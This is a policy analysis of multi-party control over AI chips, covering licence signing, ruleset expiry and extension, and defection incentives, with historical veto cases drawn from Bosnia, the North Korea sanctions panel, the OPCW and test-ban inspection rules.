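A refusal is also hard to confirm. A state can show a licence to prove that it issued one, but to prove that it issued none, it would need evidence from every device that holds its private key. If a government reported 5,000 chips as lost and all five states announced that they would not license them, that government could still secretly sign for the chips and run them in a hidden data centre.

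*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also describes joint signing of individual training runs, which Sastry and colleagues proposed. A general licence is less work for the approvers, who have to judge only the owner and not each run.

### Signing new rules, letting them expire and extending them

Aarne and Petrie propose a simple procedure for changing the ruleset. All approvers must sign each new ruleset. Each ruleset expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and owners then have to install its successor. If the approvers cannot agree on a successor, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the old one.

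The approvers would be major states or blocs, and smaller states could share a seat. If approval must be unanimous, new restrictions come late because they have to wait for the most risk-tolerant approver to agree. Suppose five approvers agree that a type of training run has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but their thresholds for banning such runs are 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 30%. Four want a ban, but the fifth does not, so the runs continue.

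Unanimity lets the most risk-tolerant approver block a new restriction, but once a restriction is in force, it also lets the most cautious approver block its removal, a case that Aarne and Petrie do not discuss. If new research lowered the estimated risk to 2%, four of the five would want to lift the ban, but the approver with the 1% limit could refuse to sign the new ruleset. The other four would have to keep extending the old one, because their chips would lock if it expired.

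Weighted voting is the main alternative. If a rule needs k of n votes to pass, a state needs n−k+1 votes to block it alone, which is 34 when 67 of 100 are required. A state might accept fewer votes if it did not know whether it or another state would be outvoted.

Expiry is necessary because owners have little reason to install stricter rules voluntarily. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions last about one month, so that engineers can correct mistakes quickly, and that later versions last longer as the firmware matures. States could instead report which version their chips run and face punishment if they fall behind, but they could then cheat in two ways. If chips accept older versions, a state can install the new rules, prove it, and then switch back. If chips reject older versions, a state can delay installing the new rules until everyone else has updated, and meanwhile do what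 those rules forbid.

Letting a smaller group extend the old ruleset prevents a single approver from pressuring the others by threatening to let it expire, but it also lets a bloc keep some chips on outdated rules. Suppose three blocs sign a stricter ruleset after new evidence of danger, and one of them also signs an extension of the old rules and sends it only to some of its own data centres. The chips there accept the extension because nothing in it shows that newer rules exist.

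The number of signatures that an extension needs determines who can abuse it.

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can extend the old rules secretly | Who can force expiry by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | any one bloc | all three together |
| 2 of 3 | any two blocs | any two blocs |
| 3 of 3 | only all three together | any one bloc |

A 2-of-3 rule prevents any bloc from doing either alone, but two blocs can still threaten the third.

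Technical measures could also counter secret extensions. Chips could prove remotely which version they run, although a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each approver keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor, which would number every signature and never sign two conflicting rulesets. They leave the details to further research. An approver that could extract keys from guarantee processors could defeat this protection.

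### An approver who has escaped the rules

Suppose one state finds a flaw in the firmware and uses it to free its own chips. It could then refuse to sign a new ruleset and wait for the old one to expire, which would lock everyone else's chips and leave its own running. Letting a majority extend the old ruleset prevents this, but the other states can then run their chips only under the old rules. To repair the flaw, or to loosen the rules so that they can catch up, they need a new ruleset, which the cheating state must sign. That state can refuse on a plausible pretext, such as a need for further tests. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility of falling so far behind could be enough to make binding rulesets unacceptable to many key states.

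Designers might try to solve this by requiring fewer signatures for repairs than for new rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates, such as a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. A processor can easily check whether a setting is within its range. It has no comparable way to check whether code labeled a repair fixes a flaw or adds a restriction, so a group that could pass repairs could probably pass anything. Requiring four of five states to sign every update would let the other four act against one that cheats, but it would also expose every state to a coalition of the other four.

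### Fallback rules, ratchets and accepted vetoes

Expiry does less damage if devices have a *fallback ruleset*, which Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset. A device whose rules have expired then continues under simpler, stricter rules instead of locking. These might allow any work on small clusters with slow outside connections, along with specific workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular model. An approver who refused to sign could then stop new research but not most everyday use of AI.

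Such a fallback might make extensions unnecessary and majority voting more acceptable, since an outvoted state could return to the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept having no frontier research indefinitely. If nobody can revoke the fallback, nobody can force owners to repair it either, so any loophole could remain open for as long as the chips last.

A more ambitious safeguard would forbid certain future rules altogether, such as a requirement that chips report to a government. David Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG concept, wanted it to include this protection. The safeguard would require an unchangeable layer of firmware with a precise definition of each forbidden rule. Engineers would struggle to write such a definition for a principle like "no rule may disadvantage a particular state".

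A *ratchet*, under which rules can only loosen, is easier to build. Designers do not force anyone to update, so owners install a new ruleset only if it gives them more freedom. Owners need not fear being spied on under later rules, but the approvers cannot respond to new dangers or make anyone fix a security flaw.

Aarne and Petrie think that after a serious AI incident, it might be reasonable for states to ban all workloads above a moderate size, then approve exceptions as they learn which ones are safe. States might start by putting the restricted chips only in data centres that run approved models. A veto would keep the existing restrictions in place, so a deadlock would be much less dangerous than when approvers must agree on each new restriction. The size limit would still weaken over time, because better algorithms would achieve more with the same computation.

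Aarne and Petrie also make a case for accepting vetoes. AI development could have grave consequences for everyone, so perhaps it should continue only while all the major parties consent. Vetoes would be more practical if research chips were separate from those that serve customers, since a veto could then stop research without cutting off services. The argument holds only if a veto also stops the research of the party that uses it, because an approver who has escaped the rules gains from halting everyone else.

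### When breaking the agreement pays

A state might also abandon the agreement openly once others detect its cheating. Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to work out when this would pay. Two blocs can keep to the agreement or race to build powerful AI. If one breaks the agreement, the other finds out and joins the race. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc, and the other quantities are:

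- W, the value of winning a race, compared with cooperation;
- d, the probability that a race ends in catastrophe for both blocs;
- q, the probability that the bloc that broke the agreement first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, so breaking the agreement is worth W × (1 − d) × q. A bloc should keep the agreement if this value is less than 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, W is 1.5 and d is 10%, so breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if q is above 74%. The figure for d draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Aarne and Petrie reason that the risk would be higher in an uncoordinated race. W would be near 1 for a state that wants little beyond what it has, and between 2 and 10 for one that values every extra resource equally,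 so they use 1.5 as a compromise. The formula gives these limits for q at other values.

| Value of winning (W) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | no limit |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 4 | 26% | 28% | 36% |

The first bloc to break the agreement would presumably have at least an even chance of winning, so the agreement fails whenever the limit is below 50%. At W = 2 and a risk of 10%, even a modest head start would make cheating worthwhile.

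Aarne and Petrie also state that the agreement is stable at any value of q if d > 1/W. The correct condition is d > 1 − 1/W, and the difference matters when the prize is large. At W = 4 and d = 30%, their condition implies that nobody would break the agreement, but a bloc with an even chance of winning would get 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 by breaking it.

The model also overstates how stable agreements are, because it assigns defeat the same value as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to other humans than see AI destroy everyone. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their main example would fall from 74% to 68%.

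The same calculation applies to joining. A leading bloc with an 80% chance of winning would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the agreement offers. The other bloc might still persuade it to join by offering concessions.

### Why verification alone may be more stable

FlexHEG devices could be used only to verify compliance, without enforcing rules. They would produce evidence of what the chips had done, and states would punish violations by other means, such as sanctions or abandoning the limits themselves. Aarne and Petrie think that such an agreement would probably be more stable than a binding ruleset, even though any state could leave at any time.

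Their reason is that the other side can respond immediately. A cheat gains only a small lead, so q stays near 50%, and breaking the agreement in the main example is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.68. But under a binding ruleset, the victim's chips stay restricted after the cheat has freed its own, and the victim may need the cheat's signature to release them. If that raised q to 85%, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.15, which would make it worthwhile.

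This comparison assumes that a state can cheat under either kind of agreement. Under a binding ruleset, it must first get around the restrictions on many chips. If that takes careful physical work on each chip, cheating will be slow and inspectors may notice it. If one software flaw frees thousands of chips at once, the ruleset is far more dangerous than verification alone. Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out such a flaw, and researchers have repeatedly found vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors.

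Binding rules still have advantages over verification. A stolen chip with a binding ruleset stays restricted unless the thief can break the ruleset, whereas verification does not stop a thief who ignores sanctions. Binding rules would also be better if a few hours of forbidden work could give one side a decisive lead, because retaliation would come too late. Aarne and Petrie thought in 2025 that such a quick lead was implausible. A verification-only agreement also leaves states with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could start a very fast race. In the model, this extra danger is a reason to keep the agreement, but it would make any collapse worse.

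### What engineers have built

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated an AI chip that runs only with several parties' signatures. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Licences that use security features in existing chips | Near-term |
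| Licences that withstand a state with physical access to the chips | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG evidence of what chips have done | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Remote disabling | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Joint signatures to start a training run | Speculative |

Joint signatures for training runs are a speculative mechanism, meaning one with no clear path to a working version. Ansari writes that "No prototype exists" and lists open questions, including who would manage the keys, who would choose the signatories and what would happen if one did not respond. Ansari adds that proposals to divide the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions also lack a detailed design.

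*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the approval of individual workloads more optimistically, at medium feasibility within two to five years. But it considers approval by a single verifier, which avoids the problems of choosing several signatories and waiting for them all to sign.

Some components are further along. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use, which could help identify what kind of work a chip is doing. In a job advert, Jonathan H says the company TamperSec is developing secure enclosures for AI hardware. When the flexHEG study appeared, Nvidia's security features covered only one AI chip at a time. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in 2026, encrypts all the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. This protects customers' data but does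 not give several governments a say over what the chips run. In a talk on flexHEG, Dalrymple (davidad) divided the remaining work into six problems and said that some still lacked a complete solution.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes replacing the single guarantee processor with thousands of security blocks spread across the chip, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating just one. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

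According to Ansari, this design fixes the public keys in the chip's permanent memory. States that shared one key could still replace an approver by issuing new shares, but they could not retire a stolen key or switch to another signature algorithm if someone broke the current one. A guarantee processor with updatable firmware avoids this problem but gives attackers a single processor to target.

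Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that an outside project with a budget of $10 million to $100 million could develop a working flexHEG system. If it fitted existing hardware easily, deployment could follow within two to four years. If manufacturers had to build it into new chips, they expected those chips to take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of that work to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

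Proposed agreements already assume some of this technology. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight of them and finds that three include firmware-based licences and four include an authority's approval before training. For a last resort, it recommends shutting down the whole facility, where the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point. This would work on chips without special hardware, but whoever controls the power supply could act without the other approvers' signatures.

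## What happens when several states must agree before acting

Governments must make a joint decision before a chip or a power switch can carry it out. Under a rule of prior consent, inspectors or an AI monitor submit evidence, each state decides whether it justifies a response, and the response begins only if all of them agree. Any state can therefore block the response by refusing or by not answering.

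States have required joint approval for air strikes, sanctions and weapons investigations. In one of the best-documented cases, the "dual key" in Bosnia, the United Nations (UN) and NATO both had to approve any air strike between 1993 and 1995.

### Two keys for one air strike

The UN sent a lightly armed peacekeeping force to Bosnia during the war that began in 1992. In the spring of 1993, the Security Council declared Srebrenica, Sarajevo and four other threatened towns "safe areas". Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali estimated that protecting them fully would take 34,000 more troops. The Council chose an option that required only 7,600 more and relied on the threat of air power.

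NATO had the aircraft, but its members disagreed about using them. Boulden's *NATO and the United Nations During UNPROFOR* traces the dual key to a bitter NATO meeting on 2 August 1993. The United States, which had no troops in Bosnia, wanted to bomb the Bosnian Serb forces besieging the towns. Britain, France and other allies had peacekeepers there and feared that the Serbs would retaliate against them. As a compromise, NATO prepared for air strikes but required UN approval for each one.

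According to *Designing Cooperation among International Organizations* (Biermann 2015), eighteen states could in principle have blocked a decision in either NATO or the UN Security Council. These were NATO's sixteen members plus Russia and China, which had Security Council vetoes. Nobody could convene both councils for every request, so the two organisations delegated approval to their secretaries-general. NATO's secretary-general passed the alliance's key to an air commander in Vicenza, Italy. The UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, kept the UN's key for air strikes, while his special representative, Yasushi Akashi, held the key for close air support, which meant bombing forces that were attacking peacekeepers.

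A request for close air support went from a UN battalion commander to a regional headquarters, then to the UN command for Bosnia in Sarajevo, and then to Zagreb, where the overall military commander, General Bernard Janvier, advised Akashi. A request for wider air strikes also had to go to New York. Biermann counts five steps on the UN side, any of which could end the request. The agreement formally had two keys, but in practice it had at least six approvers. If each of the five UN steps independently passed 90% of justified requests, only 59% would get through, the same as under a 5-of-5 vote.

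### Five days at Srebrenica

On 6 July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, which a Dutch battalion was guarding. The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) reconstructs what happened to the battalion's requests for close air support.

| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| 6 July, early afternoon, after tank fire hit an observation post | The regional headquarters approved. The chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged the request, and officers in Zagreb apparently agreed with him. |
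| 8 July, early afternoon, after another attack on the same post | Sarajevo discouraged it again and preferred to withdraw the crew. |
| 10 July, evening, as infantry appeared above the town | The regional headquarters and Sarajevo approved. Janvier postponed the decision until morning. |
| 11 July, from about 07:45 | The request reached Sarajevo at about 10:00 and Zagreb at about 11:00. Akashi approved it at 12:17, and aircraft dropped two bombs at about 14:40. |

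By then the town had fallen. Over the following days Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of its men and boys. The UN concluded that officials had turned down at least three requests and possibly five. It could not determine the exact number because officers had made some requests by telephone and left no written record.

NATO did not refuse any of these requests. The early ones never reached anyone whose approval was required, because the chief of staff in Sarajevo thought they did not meet Janvier's strict criteria for using air power. Boutros-Ghali, Akashi and Janvier met in Geneva on 8 July, and nobody mentioned the attack. When Akashi returned to Zagreb the next day, an aide told him that no request had arrived there, which was true because Sarajevo had not forwarded them.

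The early refusals also made later approval more dangerous. Serb documents and officials indicate that the attackers first had limited aims and decided to take the whole enclave only when they met so little resistance. By the evening of 9 July they were holding 30 Dutch soldiers, whom they could threaten to kill if NATO bombed. After the two bombs fell on 11 July they made this threat, and the Dutch defence minister asked Akashi to stop the air action. Akashi agreed, so the Netherlands was able to end the response even though it held neither key.

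Confusion caused several more hours of delay on the last morning. At 07:00 the Dutch soldiers were in their bunkers, expecting a large air strike to begin automatically, while their superiors were waiting for them to report a new attack. According to one account, the regional headquarters delayed a request because it was incomplete or on the wrong form. Others blame a broken fax line. The form made no difference in Zagreb, because Janvier and Akashi considered a request from 9 July still open and eventually signed that one. Meanwhile, the aircraft, in the air since 06:00, had flown back to Italy to refuel.

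Biermann argues that if the UN had delegated its key as far as NATO did, the commander in Srebrenica could have authorised strikes himself. That would probably have mattered most on 6 and 8 July, when he still wanted to use it. By the night of 9 July, however, he was advising that air support was not feasible, because he expected an artillery barrage in reply. Late the next evening, he thought it would not be useful until morning.

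A group of states sharing control of AI enforcement could have the same hidden approvers. Suppose five states must all consent, and in each one a request passes through a technical agency, a ministry and the head of government's office. If each office passes 97% of the justified requests it receives, all five states will consent to only 63% of justified requests. The inspectors could instead send each request directly to every key-holder, with a deadline and a demand for a signed answer. Intermediate officials could still advise refusal, but they could no longer keep the request from reaching the key-holders.

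### The case for the UN's key

The fear of retaliation was well founded. Boulden records that the Serbs detained 155 peacekeepers after NATO bombed Serb targets at Gorazde in April 1994, and took about 400 hostage after strikes around Bihac that November. After NATO hit ammunition depots near the Bosnian Serb headquarters in May 1995, the Serbs shelled Tuzla, killing 71 people, and placed captured peacekeepers at likely targets as human shields. The countries whose soldiers would suffer the reprisals, which did not include the United States, had a reasonable claim to a say in the bombing.

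The UN key was also meant to keep the mission impartial. Aid convoys crossed Serb-held territory and needed Serb cooperation. UN officials believed that bombing one side would make the peacekeepers a party to the war, a role the Security Council had not authorised. They also doubted that they could stop a bombing campaign once they had approved it. The UN's report credits the mission's humanitarian work with saving lives, although 117 members of the mission died.

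Kofi Annan, who submitted that report as Secretary-General, had run UN peacekeeping in 1995 and was partly judging his own decisions. He accepted that the concerns had merit but concluded that officials were wrong to announce repeatedly that they would use air power only as a last resort. He also judged their philosophy of impartiality and non-violence "wholly unsuited to the conflict in Bosnia". Boulden is more cautious about the general lesson, and suggests that the trouble over impartiality may mean it was the wrong policy for this war, not that the UN loses its impartiality whenever it works with a military alliance.

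A veto meant to protect hostages can also encourage hostage-taking. The Serbs in Bosnia had learned that seizing UN peacekeepers would prevent air strikes. General Rupert Smith, who commanded the UN force there in 1995, argued for more aggressive action to break this cycle, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

International inspectors at a suspect's data centre would be in a similar position. If their hosts could detain them whenever a shutdown order seemed likely, the inspectors' home governments would want a veto and would often use it. The agreement could make vetoes less likely by requiring inspectors to leave before the approvers vote on a harsh response, though their departure would warn the suspect.

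### How the keys changed hands before August 1995

Ministers from fifteen countries met in London on 21 July 1995. The chairman's statement promised a "substantial and decisive response" to any attack on Gorazde, although Russia objected to parts of it. Over the next eleven days NATO decided that strikes could begin if Serb troop concentrations seriously threatened a safe area, and could continue for as long as the NATO and UN military commanders thought necessary. NATO then extended this plan from Gorazde to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihac.

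Akashi worried that strikes would become almost automatic. Boutros-Ghali supported the plan anyway and gave his key for air strikes to Janvier, while Akashi handed over his key for close air support. Biermann attributes Boutros-Ghali's agreement to two firm phone calls from the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher. The change removed the civilian officials from the approval chain and settled in advance what would justify a strike.

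On 28 August a mortar shell killed 37 people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away on personal business, so the UN key had passed to Smith, who decided to use it. Concern for peacekeepers' safety delayed the response by only hours this time, while Smith waited for a UN unit to leave Serb-held territory that evening. He hid his intentions from the Serbs and the press. NATO began bombing on 30 August and flew 3,515 sorties before it suspended the campaign in September.

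Chance may have affected both decisions. Smith, who favoured firmer action, was on leave when the first requests from Srebrenica reached Sarajevo. Janvier, who had postponed a strike on 10 July, was absent when the shell hit the market. Nobody can know what either would have done in the other's place, but when one person holds a key, the result also depends on who is on duty.

Boulden describes the campaign as jointly authorised. Biermann calls it disguised unilateral action by NATO, because Russia, China and the UN secretariat still opposed the use of force and the secretariat learned of the bombing six hours late. Both descriptions are fair. A UN commander consented and could have refused, but he and Janvier came from NATO countries. Delegation kept the requirement that both the UN and NATO consent, but took the decision away from most of the people likely to refuse.

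### The rule and the disagreement behind it

The dual key rule required consent from both the UN and NATO in July 1995 and still did in August, but by then Britain and France had changed their minds about using force. This suggests that disagreement over policy caused much of the damage usually blamed on the rule.

In November 1994 NATO's members could not agree on wider air strikes around Bihac, so the alliance would not have carried them out even if it had not needed UN approval. The safe area of Zepa fell in late July 1995 after the Serbs publicly announced their attack. The London meeting had made no commitment to defend Zepa, and a faster procedure would not have produced strikes that governments did not want.

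The commanders were also divided by profession. Bucknam (1999), in *The Influence of UN and NATO Theater-Level Commanders on the Use of Airpower*, found that the UN's army generals and NATO's senior airmen disagreed about what air power could achieve. They probably would have disagreed even within a single organisation.

The dual-key rule itself gave the final decision to those most reluctant to bomb, and the long UN chain let staff officers refuse requests on their superiors' behalf. Participants in a 2015 conference on Srebrenica, many of whom had taken part in the events, agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key hampered the response, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). At the same conference, Smith blamed the failure on the broader lack of any agreed political purpose for using force.

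The two causes are hard to separate because the disagreement produced the rule. Britain and France wanted a UN key because they did not trust the United States to be careful with their soldiers. States negotiating over AI enforcement will probably do the same, with those that trust each other least demanding the most vetoes.

### When two organisations must both agree

Biermann generalises from Bosnia to a *dual consensus rule*. When international organisations cooperate, the members of each must agree among themselves, and then the organisations must agree with each other. Like Tsebelis in his theory of veto players, Biermann considers how many actors can block a decision and how far apart their preferences are. He also considers how strongly they hold those preferences, which mattered most in his cases. Many states with mild objections can still reach a compromise, but a single state that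 refuses on principle can block the decision.

His other case is cooperation between the European Union (EU) and NATO. Under the dual consensus rule, they arranged two joint military operations, in Bosnia and Macedonia, before Cyprus joined the EU in 2004. Turkey, a NATO member, does not recognise Cyprus and would not attend official meetings with it, while Greece and the EU would not meet without it. The dispute stopped official cooperation on nearly every subject, though it was unrelated to most of them. If an AI agreement gave new members full vetoes, their disputes could block cooperation in the same way.

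Biermann expects blocked partners to look for a workaround. EU and NATO foreign ministers began meeting at informal dinners, with no agenda, minutes or decisions. Officers running parallel missions off Somalia coordinated them without written records. These arrangements kept people working together, but they could not produce major decisions and depended on personal relations and Turkey's tolerance. Informal arrangements would be a poor substitute in an AI enforcement system, where outsiders need a record of who authorised each action to detect abuse.

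A partner with enough power can also act alone. After Bosnia, NATO resolved never again to accept an outside veto over its operations, and in 1999 it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's authorisation. A state that failed to get a joint order to disable a rival's chips could stop exporting chips to that rival, or sabotage or bomb its data centre. A veto over the joint response does not prevent these actions. It may even make wrongful action more likely, since a state acting alone does not have to convince anyone that its evidence is sound.

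Biermann notes that governments insist on double consent when they disagree deeply about something important, which is when it works worst. He suggests that they delegate decisions to officials, leave out one objecting state, or allow a majority vote if attempts at consensus fail. If they will accept none of these, he thinks they might do better not to cooperate at all.

### Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto

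The Bosnian Serbs, the targets of any NATO force, held neither of the keys needed to authorize it. In an AI enforcement system, the suspect's own government would often be one of the approvers, as the great powers are on the Security Council.

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. His plan kept the veto on every other subject.

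The Soviet Union rejected this. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted atomic weapons banned and the American ones destroyed first, and insisted on keeping the veto. The United States intended to keep its bombs until the controls were working. Soviet leaders also expected to be outvoted, since America's allies had a majority in the UN. The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

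The veto was only one of several obstacles, so the plan might have failed even without it. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind an earlier American draft, saw little value in the clause on punishment. He thought states would rely on early warning of a violation, which would give them time to respond by their own means. Still, the episode shows one reason vetoes are hard to abolish, since the states that hold them must first consent.

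A narrower rule would exclude only the accused from the vote. The UN Charter already requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Excluding the accused also calls for a lower threshold, because a 4-of-5 rule would give each of the four remaining states a veto.

### The end of the North Korea panel

Vetoes can also end the monitoring on which enforcement depends. In 2009 the Security Council set up a panel of experts to investigate violations of its sanctions on North Korea. The panel eventually had eight members, including experts from China and Russia, and reported twice a year. The Council had to renew its mandate about once a year. On 28 March 2024 thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The panel closed at the end of April.

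Russia had argued that the sanctions were outdated and should themselves have to be renewed regularly. It also had a more immediate interest, because the panel was investigating reports that North Korea was supplying weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine.

The sanctions survived the veto because they had no expiry date. Lifting them would have taken a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed. The panel, however, needed a new resolution to continue, so a single veto was enough to end it. An AI agreement with the same defect might keep its compute limit indefinitely while losing the inspectors who check it.

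In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. No member has an interest in shielding Russia, so the team can investigate this cooperation without risking a Russian veto.

The new team lacks much of what the old panel had. It has no mandate from the Security Council, which had called on all UN members to cooperate with the panel. Its members are allies or partners of the United States, and North Korea and Russia dismiss it as illegitimate. The panel's findings were harder for sceptical governments to dismiss as Western propaganda when Chinese and Russian experts had signed them. The new team's first report also came more than a year after the panel closed. If a similar group replaced a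 blocked AI inspectorate, it could still collect intelligence and track chip sales, but it would probably have no right to enter the suspect's data centres.

### A majority vote on chemical weapons

The investigation of chemical attacks in Syria took a different course because a second international body already existed. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint inquiry with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who was responsible. The inquiry blamed the Syrian government for several of the attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the inquiry's renewal three times in October and November 2017, and it closed.

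The OPCW could still establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but it had no general authority to name the culprit. Its members try to decide by consensus. If that fails, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a two-thirds majority of those voting to decide, and no state has a veto. At a special session on 27 June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation attribute attacks in Syria. Russia opposed the decision, saying it usurped the Security Council's role.

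The OPCW set up a new investigation team, which in April 2020 found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017. A year later the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote. They could not authorise force or require all UN members to impose sanctions, since those powers remained with the Security Council.

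This case isolates the effect of a voting rule better than the Bosnian one, in which governments' views changed while the rule stayed much the same. Russia's position on Syria did not change, but an inquiry it had been able to stop in New York went ahead under a different rule in The Hague. The comparison is imperfect because the OPCW has many more members than the Council and was voting on who could assign blame, a milder step than punishment.

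The vote also got around a veto in a more orderly way than in the other cases. The members used a procedure that Syria and Russia had accepted when they joined the convention, so the inquiry kept a legal basis and a staff. States drafting an AI agreement could likewise let a body that decides by a two-thirds vote make findings, even if the major powers insist on vetoes over shutdowns. The body could then publish the evidence even if the accused state blocked its own punishment.

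### Why famous deadlocks can mislead

Biermann chose his two cases because they were failures, and he warns that they may not be representative. Both involve NATO and high-stakes security questions. Every partnership he discusses uses some form of dual consensus, so he cannot compare dual consensus with a different rule.

Histories of shared control tend to record its harms more fully than its benefits. People remember the failure to act at Srebrenica because it led to a massacre, but a refusal that prevented a foolish air strike would have left little trace. Histories also pass over routine agreement, such as the many peacekeeping mandates that the Security Council renews without a veto. The voting record, however, understates how often vetoes prevent action, because diplomats often drop a proposal when they expect a veto.

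Prior consent would be easier to get for AI enforcement than in these cases in some ways, and harder in others. The approvers would often have days or weeks to decide on a suspicious training run, while the soldiers at Srebrenica needed an answer within hours. But the approvers would probably find the evidence harder to judge. Tank fire on an observation post is fairly obvious, yet on 10 July 1995 a UN official wrongly told the Security Council that Bosnian government soldiers, rather than Serbs, had fired on a UN vehicle. Approvers could much more easily misread logs that might show a disguised training run, or doubt them because they would rather not act.

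States could rehearse to get better evidence than history offers. Inspectors could stage a violation and send the request through the real offices in every capital, without telling most of the officials that it was a test. They would learn how long each state takes to answer and which office stops the request. A rehearsal would expose a missing form or an absent key-holder before a real case, but it could not reproduce the pressure on a government when one of its own companies is the suspect.

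## Rules that let enforcement begin without full agreement

States that demand a veto over the harshest responses may still accept rules that let some enforcement begin before everyone agrees. Under a *reversed default*, enforcement goes ahead unless enough approvers vote to stop it. A temporary power lets a few approvers act immediately, but the action lapses unless a larger number confirm it. States can also require fewer approvals to stop an activity than to restart it or take an irreversible step.

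Suppose five states share control over the hall of 20,000 chips, and stopping the chips normally takes four votes. Under a reversed default, the chips might stop 48 hours after inspectors reported a violation unless four states voted to keep them running. Under a temporary power, any two states could stop the chips for 14 days, but a longer stop would take four votes. With separate thresholds, three states might be enough to stop the chips, while restarting them would take four votes and destroying them would take five. In each version, a single ally of the accused state can no longer prevent the initial stop by refusing or failing to answer.

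Treating silence as an order to stop is an old idea. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, traces it to the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway. A driver whose train set off a warning charge on the track had to stop, and if no further signal followed, he had to treat the silence as a danger signal. This rule kept a breakdown in communication from causing a rear-end collision.

### Two inspection rules

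The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to cancel the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Cancelling requires the votes of three-quarters of all council members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty follows the usual rule that an inspection needs approval before it can go ahead.

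| | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes required | 31 to cancel | 30 to approve |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Result if too few members vote | Inspectors go | No inspection |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state can block a challenge inspection only if 31 council members vote against the inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, it needs only 22 members to vote no, abstain or stay away, so abstentions can easily decide the vote. The 82 votes that let the OPCW attribute chemical attacks in Syria were well over two-thirds of those cast, but they came from only 42% of the 193 members, well below the 59% of the council that the test-ban rule requires.

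Under the test-ban treaty, the voting default reverses once inspectors are on site. They must submit a first progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it. Drilling for samples is more intrusive and needs a majority in favour.

Neither rule has been used. No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, and the test-ban treaty is not in force because several of the states that must ratify it have not. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of stockpiling the type of nerve agent used in the Salisbury poisoning, but it did not request an inspection. A state may hold back because a request would expose its intelligence, or because inspectors who found nothing would seem to clear the accused. An AI agreement could avoid depending on one state's willingness to accuse another by letting a monitor's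 report start the 12-hour clock.

A reversed default also doesn't guarantee inspectors immediate access to the site. Under the chemical weapons rules, the host can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country before letting them into the site. A company could stop a forbidden training run and delete the logs in that time. An AI agreement would need to require the company to preserve its records from the moment an inspection is requested.

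### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the UN sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore allowed any participant in the agreement to notify the Council of significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wanted them back could veto that resolution. This procedure, known as *snapback*, was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

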